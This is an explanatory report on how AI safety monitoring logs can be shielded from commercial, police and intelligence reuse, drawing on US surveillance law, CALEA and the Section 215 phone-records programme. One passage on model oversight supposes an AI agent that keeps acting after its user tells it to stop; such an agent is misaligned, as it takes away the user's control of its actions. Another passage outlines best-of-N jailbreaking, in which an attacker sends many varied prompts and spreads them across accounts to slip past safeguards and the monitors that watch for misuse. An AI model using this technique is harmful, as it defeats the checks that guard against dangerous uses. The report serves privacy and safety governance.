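# How to keep AI safety monitoring logs from being reused for commercial or state purposes

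## What AI safety logs record and who can demand them

An AI safety log is a record that a company keeps to detect or investigate dangerous behaviour. It contains an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning text or tool actions, or a monitor's verdict on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both keep such logs to find people who want a chatbot's help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and AI systems that depart from their instructions. But a log that captures dangerous requests also captures medical worries, legal troubles and trade secrets, and advertisers, police forces and opposing lawyers all have uses for that information. Law and engineering offer different ways to restrict the logs to safety uses.

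### The contents of a log

A log mainly records the conversation. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Its output might be a score for how likely a message is to be about explosives.

Newer systems produce more records. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, pointed to OpenAI's logs of that reasoning as material that investigators could link to incident reports. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, also produce records of the commands they run, the files they open and the pages they visit. These records can reveal more than a chat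 does. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a discussion among companies and civil-society groups, that an agent connected to someone's email or browser may reach private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials.

The logs also contain the judgement, and perhaps notes, of any reviewer who examines a flagged conversation. Account details link the whole record to a customer through a name, login details and internet addresses.

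### From flag to deletion

Suppose a ChatGPT user describes, over several messages, a plan to hurt a former colleague. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems scan content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. One of these tools flags the conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. If the conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

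When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require keeping it longer. That exception has no fixed time limit.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for flagged material. Anthropic removes a deleted Claude chat from its systems within 30 days, but if automated systems have flagged the chat as a breach of the usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same two periods apply to its products for businesses. Anthropic can therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the conversation it was based on. Anyone who consults the score during that time can see that a classifier flagged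 the conversation but can't check whether it was right. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep chats longer as the law requires, to resolve disputes or to combat breaches of its policy.

| Record | Published retention period |
|---|---|
| Claude chat, deleted by the user, no flag | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude chat with a flag | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the scores |
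| Business traffic on Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days by default; longer for a safety investigation or legal duty |
| ChatGPT chat, deleted by the user | Up to 30 days after deletion; longer for security or legal obligations |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Abuse monitoring logs of OpenAI's developer interface (API) | Up to 30 days by default; longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |

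Under an option called zero data retention, AI companies do not keep eligible business customers' prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the retained text. A small set of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled path, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The retention requirement has covered Claude Fable 5.2 since November, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary return of zero retention for eligible customers while the company prepares a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI still offers zero retention but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers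 on particular models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

### Model oversight and misuse monitoring

Safety logs support two kinds of work with different data needs. Misuse monitoring examines what users try to do with the AI system, while model oversight examines what the system itself does.

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Any one of them may look like clumsy phrasing, so to detect the attack a monitor has to compare the prompts, their times, the model's answers and the account that sent them. A careful attacker will spread the attempts over several accounts, so the monitor also has to work out which accounts belong together. Detection largely fails without a stable identifier for the user. Anthropic's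 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for retention mainly because detecting misuse requires data that the company can correlate across time and accounts.

One case for model oversight, mentioned in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. To establish what happened, an investigator needs the instruction to stop, the time it arrived and the tool actions that followed. The reasoning text would help to distinguish defiance from a misunderstanding, but the user's name would add nothing. Some oversight does not need records of individual sessions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that longer-term oversight often uses aggregate data, for instance to check over days or weeks whether a system's decisions treat groups fairly.

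Monitoring AI agents for disobedience is hard to separate in practice from monitoring their users. A session that records an instruction to stop may also mention the user's employer or illness, so removing the account field does not make the record anonymous. Companies also run both kinds of monitoring over the same traffic. Still, the distinction can be used to test any proposed log. The danger of disobedient agents, for example, does not justify keeping identifiable records for years.

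### Repurposing and how to prevent it

Repurposing means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A company that passed flagged chats to its advertising team would clearly be repurposing them. Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, presents a less clear case. It allows the company to use flagged conversations for model improvement, even when the user has opted out of training, in order to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance safety research. Whether this counts as repurposing depends on how broadly the company stated its original purpose.

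Purpose limitation is the legal rule that whoever collects personal data for a stated purpose may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Its best-known form is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has its own test of compatibility. The rule applies to each later use of the data, whereas a rule about access no longer restricts someone who has lawfully obtained the record.

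Legal binding is a safeguard that restricts use through a statute, court order or contract, with penalties for breach. For example, a contract may forbid a provider to train models on a customer's prompts. Such a restriction depends on somebody discovering the breach, and a court order or later statute may override it.

Technical binding restricts reuse by deleting the data, never collecting it, merging it into totals or encrypting it. In a system that OpenAI is introducing, the company's staff receive the category and severity of an alert, while the customer keeps the text or the key to it. This stops curious employees as well as dishonest ones from reading the text, but it also means OpenAI cannot check whether the alert was justified unless the customer shares the conversation.

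### Who wants the logs

The company's own commercial teams have the easiest access to the logs because they need no warrant. Stein and colleagues note that the firms that host AI models may already process anonymized usage data for both safety monitoring and commercial reasons. Police want the logs as evidence of intent. In one arson prosecution, the government cited a defendant's question to ChatGPT about who is at fault for a fire that starts from a cigarette, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The Washington Post counted at least 12 criminal and civil cases in two years that drew on chatbot histories, as Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo*. That count is small relative to the number of users, but it is a minimum, and in some such cases police took chats from a suspect's phone without going to the company.

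Intelligence agencies may want the same records to identify foreign agents or map contacts. Civil litigants can ask a court to order a company to hand them over, as The New York Times did in its copyright suit against OpenAI. Intruders take logs without permission, so legal restrictions do little to stop them. An AI agent's log that contains login credentials is worth more to them than most chats.

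### The default in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search ordinarily requires a warrant based on probable cause. The Amendment does not restrict a company's advertising team or a private plaintiff.

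The legal analysis of records held by a company starts with the third-party doctrine, under which a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he voluntarily gives to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a caller dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Read literally, the doctrine would cover every prompt a user sends to OpenAI's servers.

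Courts have since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of emails that a commercial provider stores, and that the government needs a warrant to compel the provider to hand them over (Suarez and Mieczkowski 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, in a ruling it called narrow, that the records were protected because they exposed a person's family, political and religious associations. It also reasoned that the customer had not really shared them, because modern life requires a phone and the phone generates the records automatically.

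The U.S. Supreme Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that acquiring the defendant's location data was a search, even for a short period. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres, and they ended up with three names, including the defendant's. The Court compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though they are stored on Google's servers. The vote was 6–3, with Justice Elena Kagan writing for five of the six, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026), the legal scholar Daniel Solove reads the decision as a dramatic curtailment of the third-party doctrine, though the Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

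Congress added statutory protection in 1986 with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, when senators feared that the Constitution might not protect messages under a third party's control. One part, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what providers may disclose and sets the procedure for compelled disclosure, in which a provider must surrender records under a warrant, subpoena, statute or court order. The required procedure ranges from a subpoena for some metadata (who communicated, when and from where) to a warrant for content.

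The exceptions to the 1986 Act are what allow a company to run safety monitoring at all. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists the relevant ones:

- The user has consented. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies for this, and critics often question whether that suffices.
- The provider acts in the ordinary course of its business.
- The provider is protecting its own rights or property.
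- The provider reasonably believes that someone faces immediate danger of death or serious physical injury, in which case it may disclose to the authorities.

These permissions let a provider look and, in an emergency, tell the police, but they don't clearly require it to do either. If a privacy policy counts as consent, the provider sets the scope of its own permission by writing the policy.

### Open questions for AI conversations

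In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. *Chatrie*, decided the next month, helps the user's side considerably, but it concerns location data. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that a defendant should combine it with *Warshak*, since a prompt is content that a person composed and entrusted to a provider. That seems the better reading, but it is not yet the law everywhere. State courts have split on search history, the nearest comparison. The litigator William Fallon notes that Colorado's supreme court recognised a privacy interest in Google search history under the state constitution, while Pennsylvania's found that there is generally none in unprotected searches.

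It is uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel of lawyers who thought that many chatbots fall under the Act and that chats count as content, so obtaining them would require a warrant. They conceded that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated. They also warned that plug-ins and layered agents weaken a user's claim to protection, because more companies see the data.

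Safety logs pose a harder problem than chat histories because users never see the classifier scores or reviewers' notes and could hardly call them a personal journal. The government can therefore argue that they are the company's business records, like the bank's records in *Miller*. The counterargument is that phone customers never saw the location records protected in *Carpenter* either. The statute defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which arguably covers a score that marks a chat as a request for nerve agents. If a court disagreed, the score would be easier to obtain than the chat itself.

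National security is a separate gap, since *Carpenter* expressly left aside collection techniques that involve foreign affairs or national security.

Investigators use reverse warrants to find out who produced a known piece of data. In September 2025 federal investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors obtained a warrant that used the prompt and the reply to identify the account and required OpenAI to disclose the user's name, session histories and internet addresses. A prompt that unusual points to very few people. A warrant for everyone who asked about a common poison would cover many innocent users, and a federal appeals court struck down a geofence warrant in 2024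 as a forbidden general warrant. *Chatrie* left the lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant in that case was valid.

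## The US wiretap-capability law of 1994 (CALEA)

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), usually called CALEA, requires phone companies to build networks that police can tap with a court order. Congress passed it because American law enforcement agencies feared that digital phone equipment would prevent wiretaps, which capture communications in transit rather than the stored records governed by the Stored Communications Act. CALEA relied mainly on legal rules to reserve the ability to tap networks for authorized users. In 2024, US officials found that Chinese hackers had copied some of the information those rules were supposed to protect.

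### What carriers had to build

Before digital networks, police could tap the copper wires running into a caller's home with little help from the phone company, Judge David Sentelle writes in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). He notes that CALEA did not change the scope of the government's wiretapping powers. Those powers come from a 1968 crime statute and from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which covers surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. CALEA was meant to ensure that carriers could comply with valid wiretap orders.

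Section 103 lists four capabilities. Given a court order or other lawful authorization, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they pass, to the exclusion of everyone else's;
- isolate call-identifying information (the origin, direction, destination and termination of each communication) where it is reasonably available;
- deliver both to the government in a format that it can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
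- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the surveillance.

The first item requires the system to be selective, so one that could only record all customers at once would not comply. Under the second, when officials rely solely on their authority to use pen registers, which record the numbers a person dials, the carrier may not supply information that discloses the subscriber's location, beyond what the phone number reveals.

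To prevent misuse, Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that any interception within its switching premises has lawful authorization and is started by one of its own officers or employees. A detective with a valid order therefore can't switch on the tap from a police station, and an employee may not switch it on without an order. This is like splitting a decryption key between two holders, except that it depends on people following a procedure. A related provision of communications law requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, to make carriers keep secure records of every interception, authorized or not.

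### The limits Congress wrote in

CALEA does not let police require a particular network design or stop a carrier from adopting any equipment, service or feature. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, and anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a better one. A court may order a carrier to comply only if police have no reasonable alternative and compliance either is reasonably achievable or would have been if the carrier had acted in time.

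CALEA's encryption clause is a narrower privacy safeguard than its reputation might suggest. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. A carrier that offers encryption but keeps no key can therefore comply by handing over unreadable data. Congress accepted this technical limit on police access even in a law written for the police, which is a helpful precedent for AI companies that want their customers to hold the keys to a log.

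Congress also exempted information services, which the Act defines as services that let people create, store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". It names electronic publishing and electronic messaging as examples. A chatbot generates and retrieves text over the internet, which fits the definition closely, so CALEA very probably does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to build a wiretap capability. The broadband company that carries a user's prompts must be able to intercept the traffic, but it normally lacks the key to decrypt it.

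### From telephones to the internet

The exemption looked broad in 1994. The House committee's report on the bill even stated that internet service providers were not subject to CALEA. But the Act also contains a "substantial replacement" clause, which allows the FCC to treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if three conditions hold:

1. It provides switching or transmission of communications.
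2. Its service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service.
3. Covering it is in the public interest.

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to cover broadband and internet telephony. The FCC agreed in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005). It read "switching" to include internet routers and "substantial portion" as a test of function, so a service could qualify before many people used it. In 1994 a household's phone line carried calls and, through a dial-up modem, connected the household to the internet. Internet telephony replaced the first function and broadband replaced the second. The ruling covered internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network in both directions, and it gave companies until May 14, 2007 to comply.

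In 2002 the FCC had classified cable broadband as purely an information service under general communications law, and the Supreme Court upheld that classification in 2005. The same classification under CALEA would have exempted broadband. The FCC argued that the two statutes differ and that under CALEA a single service can have a covered part and an exempt part. It cited another passage of the House report, according to which the Act covers the transmission of an email but not its storage.

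Universities and other objectors challenged the ruling, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2006 by two votes to one. Judge Sentelle's majority opinion applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The majority found the FCC's reading reasonable for three reasons. First, CALEA has a substantial replacement clause, which general communications law lacks. Second, CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that it can cover some of a company's services and not others. Third, CALEA is a law enforcement statute, while the law behind the 2002 ruling was meant to promote competition and deregulation. The judges stressed that the exemption still applied to a broadband company's email storage and web hosting.

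Judge Harry Edwards dissented, calling part of the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". The Act exempts information services, which it defines as delivered "via telecommunications", so transmission is already part of the exempt service. Edwards argued that if the FCC could separate out the transmission and regulate it, the exemption would cover nothing. For example, email storage considered apart from transmission is no longer offered via telecommunications, so it falls outside the definition that was supposed to exempt it. He accepted that the Act could cover internet telephony, since it does the same job as a phone. He also allowed that covering broadband might help the police, but he thought only Congress could extend the Act to it.

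Edwards had the stronger reading of the text, and the majority did not really dispute this, writing that it could not set aside a reasonable interpretation for "an even better" one. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but left in place earlier decisions that relied on it. An agency that tried to extend CALEA to AI services today would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct. It would also have trouble showing that a chatbot replaces a telephone line.

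The purpose of the capability stayed the same throughout this expansion. The FCC required more companies to support police wiretaps but did not open the capability to any new class of user, though others gained access without permission.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

The clearest case of outsiders using a lawful interception function occurred in Greece, where CALEA did not apply. From 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vodafone used Ericsson switches, whose software included interception functions for police use. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that staff would use to enter authorized wiretaps and keep a record of them. The intruders installed hidden software that operated the interception functions directly and sent copies of the calls to a group of prepaid phones. The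 hidden software disrupted the delivery of text messages, and Ericsson found it while looking for the fault.

The Greek wiretaps were already unlawful, and a requirement like section 105 would not have stopped them. Employee approval is a safeguard only if no interception can happen without it, and the intruders bypassed that step by controlling the switch at a lower level.

A hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which the FCC describes as sponsored by China, broke into at least nine major US telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. It also targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The intrusions became public in autumn 2024. The evidence does not fully support the many later accounts that say the hackers broke in through the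 police wiretap system.

The strongest evidence is a November 2024 joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Investigators had found that the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The FBI repeated these findings in an April 2025 notice, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The joint statement does not identify the systems that held the information covered by the court orders.

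The main source for the hackers' access to the wiretap systems is an unnamed senior FBI official who briefed reporters in December 2024. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024), the official confirmed that the hackers had reached the systems that carriers maintain under CALEA, but said they had not necessarily entered through them. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. The briefing is good evidence of access, though weaker than a signed statement, and it counts against the claim that the hackers got in through the capability CALEA requires.

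Other claims rest on press reports. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have spent months or longer inside infrastructure used for lawful wiretap requests. The FCC's January 2025 ruling on carriers' security duties, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), repeated this but attributed it to the newspaper. Fortune (2024) reported that the FBI's remarks about court orders suggested the hackers had tried to get into programmes under FISA. The FBI official would not say which FISA systems they had reached. None of these accounts describes the hackers starting their own wiretaps, as the intruders in Greece did.

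A foreign intelligence service can check a list of wiretap targets for its own agents, even without listening to any calls. An AI company's record of which accounts it has flagged, and which of those the police have asked about, would be valuable in the same way. The agency that receives the data has to protect it too. In April 2026 the FBI classed a breach of the network it uses to manage wiretaps as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of the people under investigation.

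### The dispute over carriers' duty to secure their networks

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliges carriers to protect their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that a carrier that must ensure interceptions happen "only" with authorization must prevent every other kind, whoever attempts it. The FCC also noted that earlier bills had applied the duty only to "court ordered or lawfully authorized" interceptions, and that Congress dropped those words.

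In the ruling, which took effect immediately, the FCC told carriers that they would be unlikely to meet their duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder who enters through an office computer can move from there to the switches. The FCC also proposed detailed rules, including annual certification of security plans.

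Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider. Under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, the agency rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules on November 20, 2025, in an order also titled *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The order gives three legal reasons:

- The FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules that it has adopted after public comment. Enforcement of the bare statute belongs to the courts.
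- Section 105 covers interceptions "within its switching premises", while the January ruling reached into every part of a carrier's business.
- Most courts take "interception" to mean capturing a communication during transmission. Passwords and access controls also protect stored data, which section 105 does not cover.

The order also objects to the ruling on practical grounds. According to the order, the duty is too vague to help a carrier decide which weaknesses to fix first, and too uniform for companies of very different sizes and risks. The order favors voluntary cooperation, noting that carriers had already agreed to patch equipment faster, review access controls and share more information about threats. Carr said that no intelligence official had encouraged him to support the January ruling and that he had heard it would discourage cooperation.

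Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that section 105 plainly places a security duty on carriers and that voluntary promises provide no standard for judging a company after the next breach. The order lists security requirements that carriers already face under securities and state law, but Gomez replied that none of them had dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. If the lack of public comment was the problem, the FCC could have held a proper consultation, but her colleagues declined when she proposed one.

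The majority's point about switching premises is hard to rebut, since the phrase is in the statute and the FCC largely ignored it in the January ruling. Its complaint about procedure is less convincing, because the FCC withdrew the proposal on which the public could have commented. The FCC acknowledged that the hackers had mostly used publicly known flaws, so routine security work would have made the intrusions harder. Carriers must still build the wiretap capability and control its activation, but the FCC no longer reads CALEA as imposing a general duty to keep hackers out of the surrounding network.

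### Where the comparison with AI logs fails

CALEA is an imperfect model for AI safety logs. Congress wrote it for law enforcement, so carriers built their systems for police wiretaps. When police obtain an AI company's safety log for an unrelated tax or immigration case, they put it to a new purpose, and CALEA's safeguards do not address such reuse. Section 105 requires an interception to be authorized, and a court order for the unrelated case would satisfy that requirement.

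CALEA requires carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps, but a carrier with no wiretap order has no duty under the Act to record anyone's calls. Canada's Bill C-22 would go further by making companies keep records as well. Someone who seizes control of an idle wiretap system can listen only from then on, while someone who copies an AI company's logs obtains conversations that users had weeks earlier or, for flagged chats at Anthropic, up to two years earlier.

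A safety log is therefore more like the customer call records stolen in the Salt Typhoon hacks, which were already in storage when the hackers arrived. Under the FCC's November 2025 reading, section 105 would not protect such stored records from hackers, and it would not protect a safety log either, even if CALEA applied to AI companies.

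## The US bulk telephone records programme under Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of nearly every phone call in the United States. Whereas CALEA gave police a way to tap a chosen line, under Section 215 the government stored these records first and relied on rules about who could search them and why. AI companies that retain conversations and restrict access to them rely on the same kind of rule.

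### From a suspect's records to everyone's

In 1998 Congress allowed the FBI to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court created under FISA, for records from common carriers and a few other kinds of business. The FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act extended the power to "any tangible things" held by any business. As later amended, it required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)", according to *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the phone programme unlawful.

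The programme began after September 11 on the president's authority alone, and the government first sought the surveillance court's approval in 2006, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On May 24 of that year, the court ordered phone companies to hand over all their call records every day. The records showed the numbers at both ends, the time and length of each call, and its route through the network, but not what anyone said. The order needed renewal about every 90 days, and judges had renewed it 41 times by early 2015, usually after hearing only from the government.

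The public learned of the programme on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order to Verizon that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within a week. Its expert witness, the computer scientist Edward Felten, told the court that metadata is "often a proxy for content". A call to a hotline, for example, can reveal an addiction or thoughts of suicide.

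### Rules on using the records

The surveillance court accepted bulk collection only because the government proposed strict limits on what happened next:

- **Purpose.** The NSA could search the records only for counterterrorism.
- **Suspicion.** A search had to start from a "seed", a phone number for which there was a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to a terrorist group. One of 22 NSA officials had to approve each seed, according to the oversight board's summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014).
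- **Distance.** Analysts could look at numbers up to three "hops" from the seed: its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those.
- **Time.** The NSA had to delete the records after five years.

The suspicion test applied only to the seed. If every phone number had 75 contacts and none of them overlapped, the first hop would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875, so one approved seed would expose the records of 427,575 numbers. The NSA queried about 300 seeds in 2012, which on the same assumptions would expose the records of about 128 million numbers. Real contacts overlap, which should lower the total, but a single busy switchboard among them would raise it.

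In January 2014 President Obama cut the limit to two hops and required a judge to approve each seed. On the same assumptions, a seed then reached 5,700 numbers, about one seventy-fifth as many as before. The two-hop limit protected uninvolved callers more than any plausible tightening of the suspicion test could have.

### The 2009 compliance findings

The NSA kept an alert list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with newly received call records and notified the analysts of matches. Each number should have passed the suspicion test, but as of January 15, 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) found that these daily comparisons had breached its orders since the earliest days of the collection it authorized in 2006.

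Some NSA staff apparently believed the rules covered only "archived" data, and the software checked the records before they reached the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so under that interpretation it could choose whether to comply.

The NSA had also misinformed the court. In August 2006 it reported that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and repeated a similar description in every report until December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check it, but nobody corrected it. The NSA later admitted that no single person had fully understood the technical system.

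Analysts also broke the rules in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked for reasonable suspicion. They did not know they were searching the restricted database. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst failed to install the change, and two others still searched with 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. A second automated tool had been making unapproved searches since May 2006.

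According to a memorandum by the U.S. government (2009), the alert list came to light when it came up during a briefing that Justice Department lawyers attended at the NSA on January 9, 2009. The department followed up by email the same day, and the government notified the court on January 15. For more than two years, neither the court's regular reviews nor the NSA's internal oversight had caught the violations.

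Walton concluded that the limits had "never functioned effectively". On March 2 he barred analysts from searching the records unless the court approved a particular search or someone's life was in imminent danger. He did not accept the NSA's new technical controls as proof that the problem was solved, because earlier software changes had failed. But he let the NSA keep collecting everyone's records because the government maintained they were vital to national security. By the end of October the court was again letting approved analysts run searches and share the results with trained colleagues, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

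The secret court could impose a real penalty, but it depended on the NSA to report violations, and no opposing lawyer was present to question the NSA's account. The internal rules failed because the NSA handled the phone records much like its other intelligence data, to which the court's limits did not apply. An AI company could make the same mistake by storing safety logs in systems built for product analytics. The alert list also shows a gap in promises about who may read a log, because a rule that bars employees from opening stored conversations does not prevent software from scanning them for something new.

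### The relevance argument in court

In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the government argued that Congress had modelled Section 215 on the grand jury subpoena, which has a lenient test of relevance. Courts had upheld some very broad subpoenas, including one that required Western Union to produce more than two years of applications for money orders over $1,000 from its main Kansas City agent, although hundreds of innocent people were among the customers. The government argued that the whole archive of telephone records was relevant because the NSA could not know in advance which calls would connect two terrorists and needed a complete archive to trace the connections. It conceded that a vast share of the records had no direct bearing on terrorism.

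The Second Circuit agreed that the grand jury was the right comparison but held that it counted against the government. Even the broadest grand jury subpoenas concerned a particular inquiry or a limited period. The orders to the phone companies had neither limit, and they covered future calls. The court noted that it had once found a demand for three filing cabinets of an accountant's papers too broad.

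Section 215 also required the records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation", and the government had not named one. It listed several terrorist organizations in its applications and declared the records relevant to all the investigations into them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, had summarized the government's theory as "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations". The judges endorsed the board's criticism and added that Congress had excluded threat assessments, in which the FBI looks for possible dangers without a specific factual basis. They considered collecting records before any inquiry exists to be even further from an investigation than a threat assessment is.

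The judges' most far-reaching objection was that the argument had no limit. If phone records are relevant because a search might one day need them, then so are medical records, bank records and emails. The same reasoning would cover an AI company's safety logs.

The government's strict rules on searching the records did not make the programme lawful, because Section 215 restricted what the government could acquire. This part of the ruling is the most useful for AI logs, because a company or agency that has collected too much data cannot fix the problem by promising to search it carefully.

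The government also argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The judges disagreed because many lawmakers had not known about the programme. Members could read the classified briefing papers only in a secure room, without their staff. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the papers with other representatives.

The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, because that would have required it to confront the third-party doctrine. Congress could therefore in effect overrule the decision by passing a new statute, as Judge Robert Sack pointed out in a separate opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*. The court also refused to order the programme to stop immediately, since Section 215 was due to expire within weeks.

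### Moving the records to the phone companies

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215 and left the call records with the phone companies. The government could still obtain records up to two hops from a number, but only after the surveillance court had approved that number. According to the ACLU, the surveillance court let the NSA restart the old programme for a 180-day transition period. In a later opinion, the Second Circuit wrote that Congress had endorsed the appeals court's understanding of "relevance". Emptywheel's blog post *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015), which quotes the passage, disputes in its title that the court had defined the word. The criticism is partly fair, because the judges mainly explained what relevance could not mean.

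Under the new system, the government obtained 14 orders in 2018 and still received 434 million records, some of them duplicates, about more than 19 million phone numbers. In his statement in the 2020 PCLOB report, Adam Klein, the board's chairman, attributed this to the "exponential math" of two hops. The average was about 1.4 million numbers per order, far above the 5,700 in the simple calculation. Some of the numbers probably belonged to businesses with thousands of callers. A limit on hops works poorly unless it also excludes such hubs.

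Errors multiplied in the same way. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting the call records it had acquired under the new law since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive and it could not reliably separate them out. A civil liberties lawyer quoted by FCW said that one bad record at the first hop can produce a huge number of bad records at the second. In an August 2019 letter cited by PCLOB, the director of national intelligence told senators that the NSA had since suspended the programme and deleted the remaining records.

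Leaving the records with the phone companies stopped the NSA from searching everyone's calls at will, the practice behind the 2009 violations. But the NSA then had to rely on the companies to send accurate records. An AI company that left logs with its customers and asked for extracts when it needed them would have to rely on its customers in the same way.

### What the programme yielded

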